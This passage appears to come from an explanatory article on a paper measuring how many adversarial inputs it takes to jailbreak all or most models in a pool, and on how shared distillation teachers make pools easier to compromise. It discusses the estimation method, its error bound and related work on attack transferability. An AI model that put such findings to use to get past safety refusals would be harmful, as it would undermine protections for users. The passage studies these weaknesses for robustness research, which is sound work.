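| After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus | 1.728 | 1.08 |
| Eight models, original | 5.408 | 2.72 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 4.072 | 1.90 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus | 3.824 | 1.80 |

Both pools became easier to compromise at each step, but neither teacher consistently had the larger effect. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered the average number of inputs needed to compromise the whole pool by 25% with eight models and by 6% with six. Adding Claude Opus as a teacher lowered it by a further 6% with eight models and 44% with six. An average of 1.728 means that, for at least one request in eight, at most one input was needed to compromise all six models.

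These results are weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than the digit experiment, because distillation may also have made each language model less likely to refuse. In a separate pool of ten small models, SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%, but individual robustness also fell, by 5.3%. The count for a whole pool is especially sensitive to a single resistant model. If one input breaks seven of eight models and the eighth resists every attack, the request counts as eight inputs. If the eighth then becomes vulnerable, the count can drop to two or even one. The figures for a majority depend less on one such model and show a similar pattern.

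A model that answers the harmful request without any attack also counts as compromised. The paper is inconsistent about which models were in each pool and which version of Claude Opus supplied the answers. It also has no comparison pool in which the models had the same amount of extra training but each had a different teacher, so it is hard to say how much of the decline comes from sharing a teacher and how much from the extra training.

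### How the attack's strength affects the count

Finding the smallest set of inputs exactly is not feasible, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it. They search for one input that compromises as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they reach the required coverage. Every count in the table is an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller set.

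A weak attack makes a pool look more diverse than it is. Suppose one input would compromise all eight models, but the search finds only inputs that each work on one model. The estimate is then eight inputs instead of one. If the search cannot compromise some of the models at all, the pool gets the highest possible score.

They prove a limit on part of this error. Let *k*\* be the true minimum, *k̂* the estimate and τ the number of models to compromise. If every search finds an input that compromises at least a share α of the models that the best available input would, then

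$$k^* \leq \hat{k} \leq \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right) k^*$$

For all eight models, even a perfect search (α = 1) guarantees only that the estimate is at most about three times the true minimum. If each search is half as good as the best possible, the factor is about five. Nobody can observe α, so the theorem doesn't show how far the reported 5.408 might be from the true minimum.

The comparison before and after distillation has the same problem. The count could fall because the models' weaknesses overlap more, or because this attack works better on the distilled models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report the same trend with other attacks, which makes the second explanation less likely.

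Other work on distillation partly supports their result. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested three pairs of language models and found that distilling one model from the other made attacks transfer better between them in every pair. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), however, student models learned a teacher's general abilities but little of its hidden tendency to refuse whenever a trigger appeared, at least when they were trained only on the teacher's written answers. Models with the same teacher are therefore more likely to share weaknesses, but knowing that they share a teacher is not enough to tell which weaknesses they have.

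Someone choosing models for a committee may not know which of them were trained from the same teacher model. They can tell little from the developers' names, since the Google and Writer models made nearly identical errors on HELM.
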